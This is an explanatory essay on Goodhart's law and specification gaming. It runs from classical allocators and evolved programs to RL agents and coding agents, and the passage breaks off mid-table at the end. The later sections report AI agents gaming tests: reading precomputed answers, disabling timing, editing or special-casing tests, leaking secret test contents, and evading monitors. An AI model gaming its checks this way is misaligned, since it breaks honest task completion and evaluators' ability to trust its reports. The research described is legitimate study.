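A failure's category doesn't determine its severity. To study severity, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error, and consider only the top fraction $\alpha$ of options ranked by the proxy. If the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero among these options, further optimization is useless, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If the correlation becomes negative, further optimization is harmful, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

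The result depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang first assume that the errors are independent of the goal. When both follow bell curves, the correlation fades extremely slowly. When the goal has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the goal improves and then plateaus. When the errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors rare but not negligible, the goal improves, then gets worse, and then returns to the level of a random choice.

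Harm is possible under a power law because an option that needed a larger error to reach the threshold $m$ tends to overshoot it by more. An option with true value $g$ that passes a high threshold has an expected score of

$$m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that huge errors are rarer. This score is higher when $g$ is lower, so among the options that pass, the worse ones tend to look better.

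For an overall correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against being more selective than the top 14% when errors follow a power law, but their rule of thumb allows selecting about one option in 50 billion when errors follow a bell curve. Exact solvers are highly selective, since even a single drone with ten targets has 3,628,800 possible visiting orders and the solver returns one.

In Alighanbari's four-target test, no sensor error exceeds half a point, which limits the harm. An allocator that picks targets by these readings loses at most 1 point of true value per target compared with the best choice.

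The risk-ignoring planner is in a worse position because its errors depend on the goal. The error in a plan's score is the value the fleet can expect to lose to enemy fire, so the most dangerous plans have the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when errors depend on the goal, optimizing the proxy can make the goal infinitely bad, even if the errors average zero at every level of the goal. The air raid is far less extreme, but at seven times the normal threat, the highest-scoring plan is worth 68.6 points less than leaving the fleet at base.

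In a simulation in the same paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared 100,000 versions of a simple content recommender, using a proxy with one wrong number, which underestimated how easily the user becomes addicted to the content. Across all versions, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best version for that goal scored 56,539. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but they argue that a strong Goodhart's law could affect almost any algorithm that changes a complex environment, even without machine learning. An allocator is such an algorithm, because its drones change the environment when they destroy air defences.

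*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and defines the terms by what happens to the goal. The effect is benign if the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. These definitions differ from those in the 2024 paper, which calls the case of a capped goal with power-law errors strong. The 2025 paper classes that case as weak because the goal ends at its average rather than its minimum.

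For bell curves in which the goal varies more than the error, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

when the threshold $m$ is high. Here $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and independent errors, the goal reaches 80% of the threshold, as in the earlier example of the target that read 2 points above average. If the sensor tends to overrate valuable targets, with $c = 0.2$, this falls to 73%. If it tends to underrate them, with $c = -0.2$, it rises to 94%. The effect is benign in all three cases. In another of their examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, and optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum.

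### The fit, case by case

In this table, a close fit means that optimization, or someone's response to it, broke a relationship that had held before.

| Failure | Nearest category | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimated targets | Regressional | Close | High readings include lucky noise |
| Churning | Regressional | Partial | Noise reorders targets, but the harm comes from unpriced switching |
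| Turns that are too sharp | Extremal | Close | The solver chose speeds where the turning model fails |
| Flight through a wall | Extremal | Close | The solver chose timing that the checks miss |
| Too many high-priority tasks | Extremal | Close | The fixed weights mislead only near the maximum score |
| Risk-ignoring raid under high threat | Extremal | Partial | The enemy changed the relationship, and the solver then chose a plan with a large error |
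| Fixed-risk fleet at base | Causal | Partial | The model ignores the effect of strikes, but the chosen plan is not overvalued |
| Overlapping bids accepted together | Causal | Close | One assignment reduces the value of the next |
| Idling to collect a waiting bonus | Causal | Close | The vehicle creates the wait that earns the points |
| Blocking another robot | Causal | Close | The robot breaks the assumption that tied the specification to the goal |
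| Starvation | None | Poor | The score and the waiting time were in conflict from the start |
| Needless detours | None | Poor | Optimization does not favour the waste |
| Decoys | Adversarial | Close | The enemy puts large errors on worthless targets |
| False bids and inflated priorities | Adversarial | Close | People distort the numbers that the allocator rewards |

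## What search without learning shows about gaming

A classical allocator has no training, no memory of past missions and no intentions, yet it can time a flight so that a vehicle crosses a wall between two position checks, or leave a drone idle on the ground to collect a bigger bonus. So neither learning nor intent is necessary for behaviour that fits the definition of specification gaming. But some bad plans result from poor search, and an engineer has to set those aside before concluding anything about gaming.

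### Weak search or a bad objective?

In Alighanbari's two-target example, the greedy drone flies first to the more valuable target and scores 17.2 points, although the opposite order would score 21.5. The other target is nearer and almost on the way. Visiting it first reduces the score at the far target by about a quarter of a point, whereas leaving it until last reduces the score at the near target by about four and a half points. The better order also finishes sooner, after about 2.1 units of time instead of 3. The objective was correct, but the solver optimized only the first step.

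In the larger trials, with eight drones and 40 waypoints, planning three waypoints ahead instead of one raised the score from 813 points to 879. Planning two or three waypoints ahead also cut the last drone's finishing time from 21 to 14, and the sum of all the drones' finishing times fell from 127 with one waypoint to 101 with two and 92 with three. The objective doesn't include finishing times, so they help check that the higher-scoring plans were better, but the check is only partly independent because the objective's discount rewards early visits.

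The earlier test of switching to a stronger solver while keeping everything else fixed is more informative if the engineer measures the real outcome as well as the score. If both improve, the old solver was at fault. If the score rises but the outcome gets worse for the commander, the fault is in the specification or the data, because the new solver is better at optimizing the objective. If the score stays the same but the outcome changes, the objective doesn't distinguish between the two plans, as with the needless detour.

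Evaluating an allocator requires outcomes from a source other than its own planning model. A simulator that treats risk as fixed would reproduce the fixed-risk planner's result that the fleet should stay at base. The evaluation also needs more than one mission, because drones can be lost by chance.

*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of translation software, calls the two faults search errors, where the program fails to find the highest-scoring translation, and model errors, where a worse translation scores higher than a better one.

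### When a weaker solver gives better service

A bad objective can go unnoticed when search is weak. In the earlier starvation example, a 10-point task waits while a new 20-point task arrives at every step. Suppose the 10-point task comes from one village and the 20-point tasks from another, and a round-robin dispatcher, which ignores points, serves the villages in turn. The total score is then 171 points if the 10-point task is served first and 171.9 if it is served second. An exact solver scores 180 and never serves it. Upgrading from the dispatcher to the exact solver therefore raises the score by about 5%, but the village with the 10-point task no longer gets its delivery. The objective was just as faulty before the upgrade, but nobody had a reason to notice while both villages were being served.

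A weak solver can still reveal the fault. A greedy solver also starves the task, because it chooses 18 points over 9 at every step. The round-robin dispatcher avoids starving the task only because its choices don't depend on points.

This has been measured in machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) studied programs with two parts. A trained neural network gives every possible translation a probability, and an untrained search looks for the most probable one. The usual method is beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the few most probable partial ones. They replaced it with an exact search. Each added word lowers a translation's probability, so the exact search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English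 sentences into German. The last column gives BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, keeping ten | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the translation network gave its highest score to an empty translation. Beam search appeared to work well because it usually failed to find the highest-scoring translation.

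The table also shows a limit of the solver test. Going from greedy to beam search improved both the score and the translations, so an engineer who stopped there would have concluded that the solver was at fault and the objective was sound. The problem with the objective appeared only after the next solver upgrade. An objective that passes the test with the solvers tried so far may still fail with a stronger one.

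The gap was hard to patch. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source sentence, exact search returned a cluster of translations only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. Dividing each score by the translation's length corrected the lengths. With that correction, exact search scored 36.4 BLEU on a subset of the sentences, still slightly below the 37.0 that beam search scored on the same subset without it. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) found that a different training objective could reduce search errors and model errors together, though the settings that did so didn't always give the best BLEU score.

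Exact search is harmless when the score is good. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) applied exact search to networks that inflect words, such as turning "run" into "ran". The empty string was the highest-scoring answer only in extreme cases, such as when networks were trained on fewer than 100 examples.

### Why the outcome can rise and then fall

A higher score can help the commander up to a point and then do harm, as with the vehicle that had ten steps to divide between high and low tasks. Another invented example shows what determines that point. A fleet has 12 flight hours. A delivery takes two hours and a survey takes one. Each earns one point under the objective, but the commander values a delivery at 3 and a survey at 1.

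| Solver | Plan | Score | Value to the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2 deliveries, 2 surveys | 4 | 8 |
| Better | 4 deliveries, 4 surveys | 8 | 16 |
| Exact | 12 surveys | 12 | 12 |

While there are spare hours, doing more of any task both raises the score and helps the commander. Once the hours are used up, the only way to raise the score is to replace deliveries with surveys.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens in small artificial worlds, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. Each world had a true reward, and each proxy blended that reward with a random one. Their program was given all the rules of each world and calculated its behaviour by value iteration, a planning method that involves no trial and error. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they made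 the program follow the proxy more strictly. The effect was milder for short-sighted agents. This fits the earlier example of the idle drone, which waited longer when it planned further ahead.

The 19.3% figure depends on how Karwowski and colleagues generated the worlds and rewards, so it is not an estimate for drone fleets. The experiments show that the rise and fall can happen without any learning from experience, though it often doesn't.

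### Evolved designs, programs and creatures

Evolutionary algorithms are search programs modelled on breeding. They make random changes to a population of candidates, score each candidate with a formula called the fitness function, and copy the ones that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of surprising results, selected as the "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. Because of that selection, the collection can establish that something happened but not how common it is.

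The closest cases to an allocator's plan are fixed designs, which have no behaviour. An earlier optimization method had identified two families of lens systems as probably the best possible. An evolutionary search then found one that scored twice as well and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Like the translation case, this is a solver swap, and the stronger search exposed a missing limit on thickness.

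In another case, physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the search looked for low-energy arrangements. It put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected the model, the search returned a result that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

GenProg repairs faulty software by changing its code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which the tests counted as in order. In another experiment, a version's score depended on how closely its output matched a set of target files. One version deleted the files, and the test code then gave every version a perfect score. When researchers limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

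Simulated creatures exploited both scores and physics. In 1994, Karl Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. In later work by Cheney and others, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures made of fewer cells. Some creatures evolved to have only a few cells, so their lowest parts could sink into the ground between two steps. The simulator then pushed them upwards repeatedly, which made them vibrate and drift quickly along the ground. The drone that crosses a wall between two checks exploits the same weakness, but these creatures also lengthened the interval between checks.

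One of the stories looks a lot like deception. Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever one mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs, but programs appeared that only sometimes performed the tasks that made them copy faster, so some of them passed the test.

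No program had to plan this, because the deletion rule removed fast copiers except those that happened to be slow during the test, and the survivors multiplied. Ofria eventually fixed the problem by comparing each program's speed in normal operation with that of its ancestors.

### The program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays old Nintendo games. The paper appeared on 1 April at a humorous conference, but the program is real. It takes a short recording of a person playing and finds values in the console's memory that tend to go up, such as the score or the character's position, which it uses as its objective. The program then plays in an emulator, a software copy of the console that can save the game and return to the saved moment. It tries many sequences of button presses, rates each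 by where it leads, commits to the next ten frames (a sixth of a second) and repeats.

The program plays Tetris badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, so it stacks pieces quickly, leaves gaps and never completes a line. It pauses the game just before the last piece would end it, and never resumes.

The objective explains the pause in Tetris more simply than a refusal to lose does. Murphy suggests that pausing in another game looks like modest progress because some memory values, such as the position in the music, continue to increase. The objective for Tetris also seems to include counters that rise with every frame. With the game about to end, pausing probably scored better than anything else the search could find.

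Pausing was also useful in Bubble Bobble. The program paused for about a thousand frames while it searched for a good continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. In Tetris, there was probably no good continuation left to find.

Murphy's program does a little learning. It derives the objective from the recording before play begins. It also cuts the recorded button presses into ten-frame pieces and tries common pieces more often. The pause button was available because the recording included the presses needed to get through the menus. During play, the program adjusts how likely it is to retry a piece based on whether the piece seemed to help, though Murphy thinks this adjustment is probably unnecessary. The program has no neural network and does not practise Tetris beforehand, so it found by searching during play that pausing would score well.

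Murphy also blamed the search for a fault in the objective. In one level of Super Mario Bros., Mario kept jumping onto a ledge to collect coins and then stayed there until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing time on the problem, mostly improving the search. The fault was in how the program weighted memory values. Each weight should have been a value's normalized level at the end of the recording minus its level at the start, but a bug set the starting level to zero. A value that fell from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore got a weight of 0.5. It should have had no influence, because the program sets negative weights to zero.

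After Murphy corrected the weights, Mario collected the coins, jumped back down and finished the level on the first try. Murphy concluded that a simpler search might be enough and that the objective needed more work. At the start of the next level, Mario jumped into a pit. Murphy thinks this was the best option the program could find, since dying moved Mario back only one screen and the objective didn't include the number of lives.

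### How much learning was there?

These systems differ in what the search changed and in what, if anything, they learned.

| System | What the search changes | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact allocator | Routes and assignments | Nothing |
| Translation program | The words of a translation | The scores come from a trained network, but the search learns nothing |
| Lens and carbon searches | Shapes or positions | Good candidates survive from one generation to the next, but the finished design learns nothing |
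| GenProg | Program code | Good changes survive from one generation to the next |
| Sims's creatures | Bodies and small neural networks | Selection shapes both over many generations |
| Murphy's game player | Button presses | An objective and common button sequences from one recording, plus small adjustments during play |

Evolution is a borderline case because the population preserves changes that scored well, which is a kind of memory. An evolved neural network is therefore closer to a trained agent than to an allocator. One team used an evolutionary algorithm to set the weights of a network that plays the Atari game Q\*bert. The evolved network exploited a bug that raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Training the same network on rewards might have produced the same behaviour. The carbon-atom example is better evidence that gaming needs no learned behaviour, and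 the exact allocator is better still, since it retains nothing from one problem to the next.

### What gaming requires

Gaming seems to need only a gap between the specification and the goal, and enough search to find a plan that exploits it. The amount of search needed depends on the gap. Lehman and colleagues note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task. A tall body that falls over is much easier to find than a working set of legs, so even a crude search will find it. The bug in Q\*bert was harder to reach, and people had played the game for decades without its original developers learning of it. A specification can therefore look sound for years until someone applies a better solver, and something similar may explain why some trained agents start gaming only once they are capable enough.

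An exact solver makes the cause easier to locate, because its proof of optimality rules out weak search. If the commander prefers a different admissible plan, the fault must be in the objective, the planning model or the data. If the allocator rejects the commander's plan as inadmissible, the constraints need checking. Murphy had no such proof, which is partly why the search was blamed for so long. Trained agents also lack one, so a disappointing result may mean that the reward was wrong or that training never produced the behaviour the reward favoured.

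This evidence cannot explain how a trained system comes to have aims, if it has any. An allocator's objective is an input that someone wrote, and running the solver doesn't change it, whereas training changes the system itself. Gaming without intent in a simple program also doesn't rule out intent in a more complex one. Ofria's programs show that a system can perform differently under test without any plan to deceive, but if a trained model did the same, researchers would still have to investigate the cause.

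## How trained agents game their objectives, from traffic control to coding

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more next time. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, applied this method to a problem close to fleet allocation. They trained neural networks to drive some of the cars at a simulated highway junction and rewarded them for the average speed of the traffic. Some networks earned more by never letting their own cars join the highway.

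The experiment is old, and its networks were tiny compared with current language models; one had a single hidden layer of four units. But Pan and colleagues chose the goal, the reward and the size of each network, so causes are easier to identify than in a commercial model.

### The car that never merged

Cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy straight road. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, making them go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The trained network sets the acceleration of the rest. It receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

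Pan and colleagues wanted short commutes without much acceleration. In one version of their experiment, the reward used average speed in place of commute time. Smaller neural networks merged their cars onto the main road, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because cars on the main road greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but the average commute got much longer because the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived.

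Average speed and average commute time can rise together, as in this hypothetical example. Ten cars each have 1 km to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds, and the average speed rises to 22.5. If the stopped car takes ten minutes to arrive, the average commute rises to 96 seconds. By stopping, one car can lower the average speed by only a tenth of its own speed, but it can lengthen the average commute without limit.

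The car on the ramp is like the starved 10-point task, since letting it through would reduce the other cars' contribution to the objective by more than it would add. In the ten-car example, an exact planner with no training would also hold the car back if it maximized average speed. The smaller networks gave better service because they were worse at maximizing the reward, much as beam search gave better translations because it failed to find the empty translation.

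### Wrong weights, wrong measures and partial coverage

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulators, which covered traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the faults into three kinds. The last column below shows how many of the faulty rewards they report led to a drop in the true reward.

| Kind of fault | Example from traffic control | Possible counterpart in a fleet | True reward dropped |
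|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right terms with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Too few points for low-priority tasks | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological: a different measure of the same concept | Average speed instead of commute time | Counting a task as done when the drone arrives | 3 of 4 |
| Scope: measuring only part of the system | Measuring speed only near the junction | Timing deliveries only in villages near the base | 1 of 1 |

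Nine cases are too few to conclude that wrong weights are the least dangerous fault, and the count depends on what the researchers varied. In Riverraid, for example, one reward gave too little weight to smooth flying. Making the network larger did no harm, but training it for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

The researchers also choose the "true reward". In the insulin simulator, the faulty reward measured risk to the patient's health, and the true one measured the cost of treatment for a patient with little money. Many doctors would call the larger networks a success because they reduced the health risk, even though the extra insulin they used cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

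In four of the five harmful cases, including the switch from merging to stopping, the behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Someone who had tested only the small networks would have had little warning of the change.

Pan and colleagues also made an agent more capable by letting its network control a car's acceleration more finely. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. By the solver test described earlier, this suggests that the proxy failed to distinguish better driving from worse. Greater capability sometimes helped. In another version of Riverraid, agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true measure was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that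 kept the plane motionless at the start of the level while the game continued.

Most of the harmful proxies were positively correlated with the true reward. The exception was the merging task, where the correlation was negative. Speed and commute time conflicted there even without extreme optimization, so the task fits Goodhart's law as poorly as starvation does.

### When can a proxy be hacked?

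A positive correlation is therefore not enough to make a proxy safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a much stricter standard. They consider policies, which are rules for choosing actions. For an allocator, a policy can simply be a plan. $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two available policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

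$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes the real outcome worse.

Suppose a drone can either deliver two parcels or make one delivery to a distant hospital. The proxy objective gives one point per delivery, while the commander values the parcels at 1 and 1.5 and the hospital delivery at 2. The parcel plan scores 2 and is worth 2.5, and the hospital plan scores 1 and is worth 2, so the crude proxy still ranks them correctly. If the hospital delivery is worth 3, the hospital plan is better but still scores lower, so the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues use the same numbers for a robot that cleans three rooms. Roughly, a proxy can leave out details as long as they never add up to more than the things it counts.

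Starvation meets the definition, because neglecting the low task raises the score. The needless detour does not, because it leaves the score unchanged.

The standard is much harder to meet when policies can be random. In the version where the hospital delivery is worth 2, a policy that delivers both parcels with probability 0.6, and otherwise leaves the drone at base, scores 1.2 on average and is worth 1.5. The hospital plan scores only 1 but is worth 2, so the proxy is hackable after all.

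Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies that score close to the best doesn't remove the problem. For a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that doesn't just copy the true ranking always exists if at least two of the policies behave differently. An exact allocator chooses from a finite list of plans, so in principle it can have an unhackable objective, though the theorem doesn't show that such an objective would be useful.

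The standard is probably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge when they write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A single wrongly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no solver would ever return either policy. If the drone has time for all three deliveries, an exact allocator will make all three, however the objective ranks the alternatives.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition in 2024 that suits exact solvers better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as requiring that the proxy correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as current practice. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the earlier example with 12 flight hours, the exact solver's plan of 12 surveys was worth 12 to the commander. If the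 fleet used to make four deliveries and four surveys, worth 16, the solver's plan is hacking. If the fleet used to make two of each, worth 8, the plan is an improvement and the definition does not apply, though a better plan still exists. The correlation requirement may also exclude Pan and colleagues' merging task.

### When the score is learned too

In all these cases, someone wrote the reward as a formula. Developers of language models often use a reward model instead, because nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a developer optimizes a reward model's score for too long.

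Asking people to rate every answer would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they call its score the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

They then optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score $R$ closely followed these formulas:

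$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ determines the early gains, and $\beta$ determines how quickly further optimization cancels them. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy model. In either formula, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, it peaks at $d = 2$ and returns to its starting value at $d = 4$. Since the KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, the peak corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. Under these assumptions, stopping a little late therefore loses little of the gain.

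Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was little better than chance.

Bell-curve noise in the proxy, like that in the earlier sensor example, would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy, so it cannot explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model scores length highly. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer improves them.

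Best-of-$n$ resembles an allocator because a program searches the language model's answers without changing the model. But training produced both the score and the model, which isn't true of an allocator.

Larger networks did more harm in the traffic experiment, but Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimized by almost the same amount. They tried only two sizes, so this is weak evidence. Perhaps a small traffic network could not learn to exploit the reward, whereas both language models could already write the kind of answer that the reward model scores too highly.

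Real raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people, and they say their experiment cannot capture the further damage from optimizing for such answers.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of how optimization amplifies such errors. It treats the learned reward $r$ as a mixture:

$$r = w\,q + (1 - w)\,s$$

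Here $q$ is the chance that a person finds the answer acceptable, $s$ is an irrelevant feature that the reward model has learned to reward, and $w$ is the weight on $q$. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write a plain answer, which 90% of people accept, or a padded one, which 60% accept. The average acceptance rate is 75%. If $s$ measures length and is 0.2 for the plain answer and 0.8 for the padded one, and $w$ is 0.5, the plain answer gets a reward of 0.55 and the padded one gets 0.70.

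A common form of training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the model writes the padded answer 82% of the time, and acceptance falls to 65%. An accurate reward would have raised acceptance to 89%. In the paper's own two-answer example, training also lowers acceptance, even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

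### Coding agents and their tests

Current language models often work as agents that write and run code over many steps, and automatic tests usually score the result. The agent may be able to read or change those tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how such agents behaved when METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave them software development and AI research tasks. METR counted a run as reward hacking if the agent tried to change the tests or scoring code, gain access to the answer used for checking, or exploit some other loophole.

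In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer, so o3 wrote code that found this answer in the running program and returned it. The code also disabled a step needed to time it properly, which made it look almost infinitely fast.

How often o3 hacked depended heavily on the tasks. METR found hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of its task suites. The rate on another suite, RE-Bench, was more than 43 times as high, or at least 30%, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that the rates differ because RE-Bench lets the agent see the whole scoring function, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

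These agents received no reward for their scores during the evaluation. METR interprets the behaviour as a habit learned in training, where similar tricks would have earned reward. That is plausible, but an evaluation of the finished model cannot show which training tasks produced the behaviour.

A low measured rate of cheating on ordinary tasks can mean that an agent is honest, that it had no need to cheat or that nobody noticed when it did. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this ambiguity by creating tasks that no honest solution can pass, so any pass counts as cheating. They altered the tests for existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions. If a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test might demand 3. In another version, the original test remains and a new one contradicts it. The instructions tell the agent not to modify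 the tests, and to stop and explain if it finds a faulty one.

Of the tasks, 349 were based on SWE-bench, which involves repairs to large software projects, and 103 on LiveCodeBench, which consists of shorter programming problems. Each task came in two versions, one with a single altered value and one with contradictory tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with an altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with an altered value.

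Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected value, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, so that it could match two different required values at once. Editing tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

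An exact allocator given contradictory constraints reports that no admissible plan exists. Zhong and colleagues let their agents do something comparable by outputting a phrase that flags the task for a human and ends the run. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

The wording of the prompt also affected how often models cheated. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser instruction and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. METR had less success changing the prompt for o3 on one RE-Bench task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints METR's figures. With the original prompt, o3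 planned to hack in 80% of runs. The rate was also 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, 95% with a request to use only the methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70% with a request not to reward hack.

METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so these differences amount to two or three runs and could easily be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour. The contrast may be because Zhong and colleagues' strictest instruction told the agent what to do instead of cheating, though the tasks also differed.

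### What counts as cheating

Passing an impossible test, one that contradicts the instructions, is nearly conclusive evidence of cheating. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had instructions to replace outdated settings in a database program, but the altered test required the old setting to take priority. The agent followed the test and explained that this preserved backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say that it may have invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A second AI model, which they used to detect cheating, accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks.

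Ordinary tasks are harder to judge. In one of METR's programming tasks, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to contest questions, although nobody had supplied any answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training. It left another task out of its figures because it could not tell whether the models were exploiting a weak check or had forgotten a rule. *EvilGenie* (2025), another set of coding tests, includes a few problems with several correct answers, but the tests accept only one, sometimes an arbitrary one. Agents hacked these problems far more often. Hard-coding the expected answer breaks the rules, but a programmer who followed them would have almost no way to pass.

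Different detection methods also catch different cases. METR checked the same set of runs by an older Claude model in two ways, by reviewing unusually high scores and by asking another model to look for cheating. Both methods found the same two cases, but two others were found only by the reviewing model and one only by the score check. METR therefore warns that its cheating rates may be significant underestimates.

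These judgements can overwhelm measurements of a model's ability. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

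METR defined cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected rate was the highest of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with these runs:

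| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
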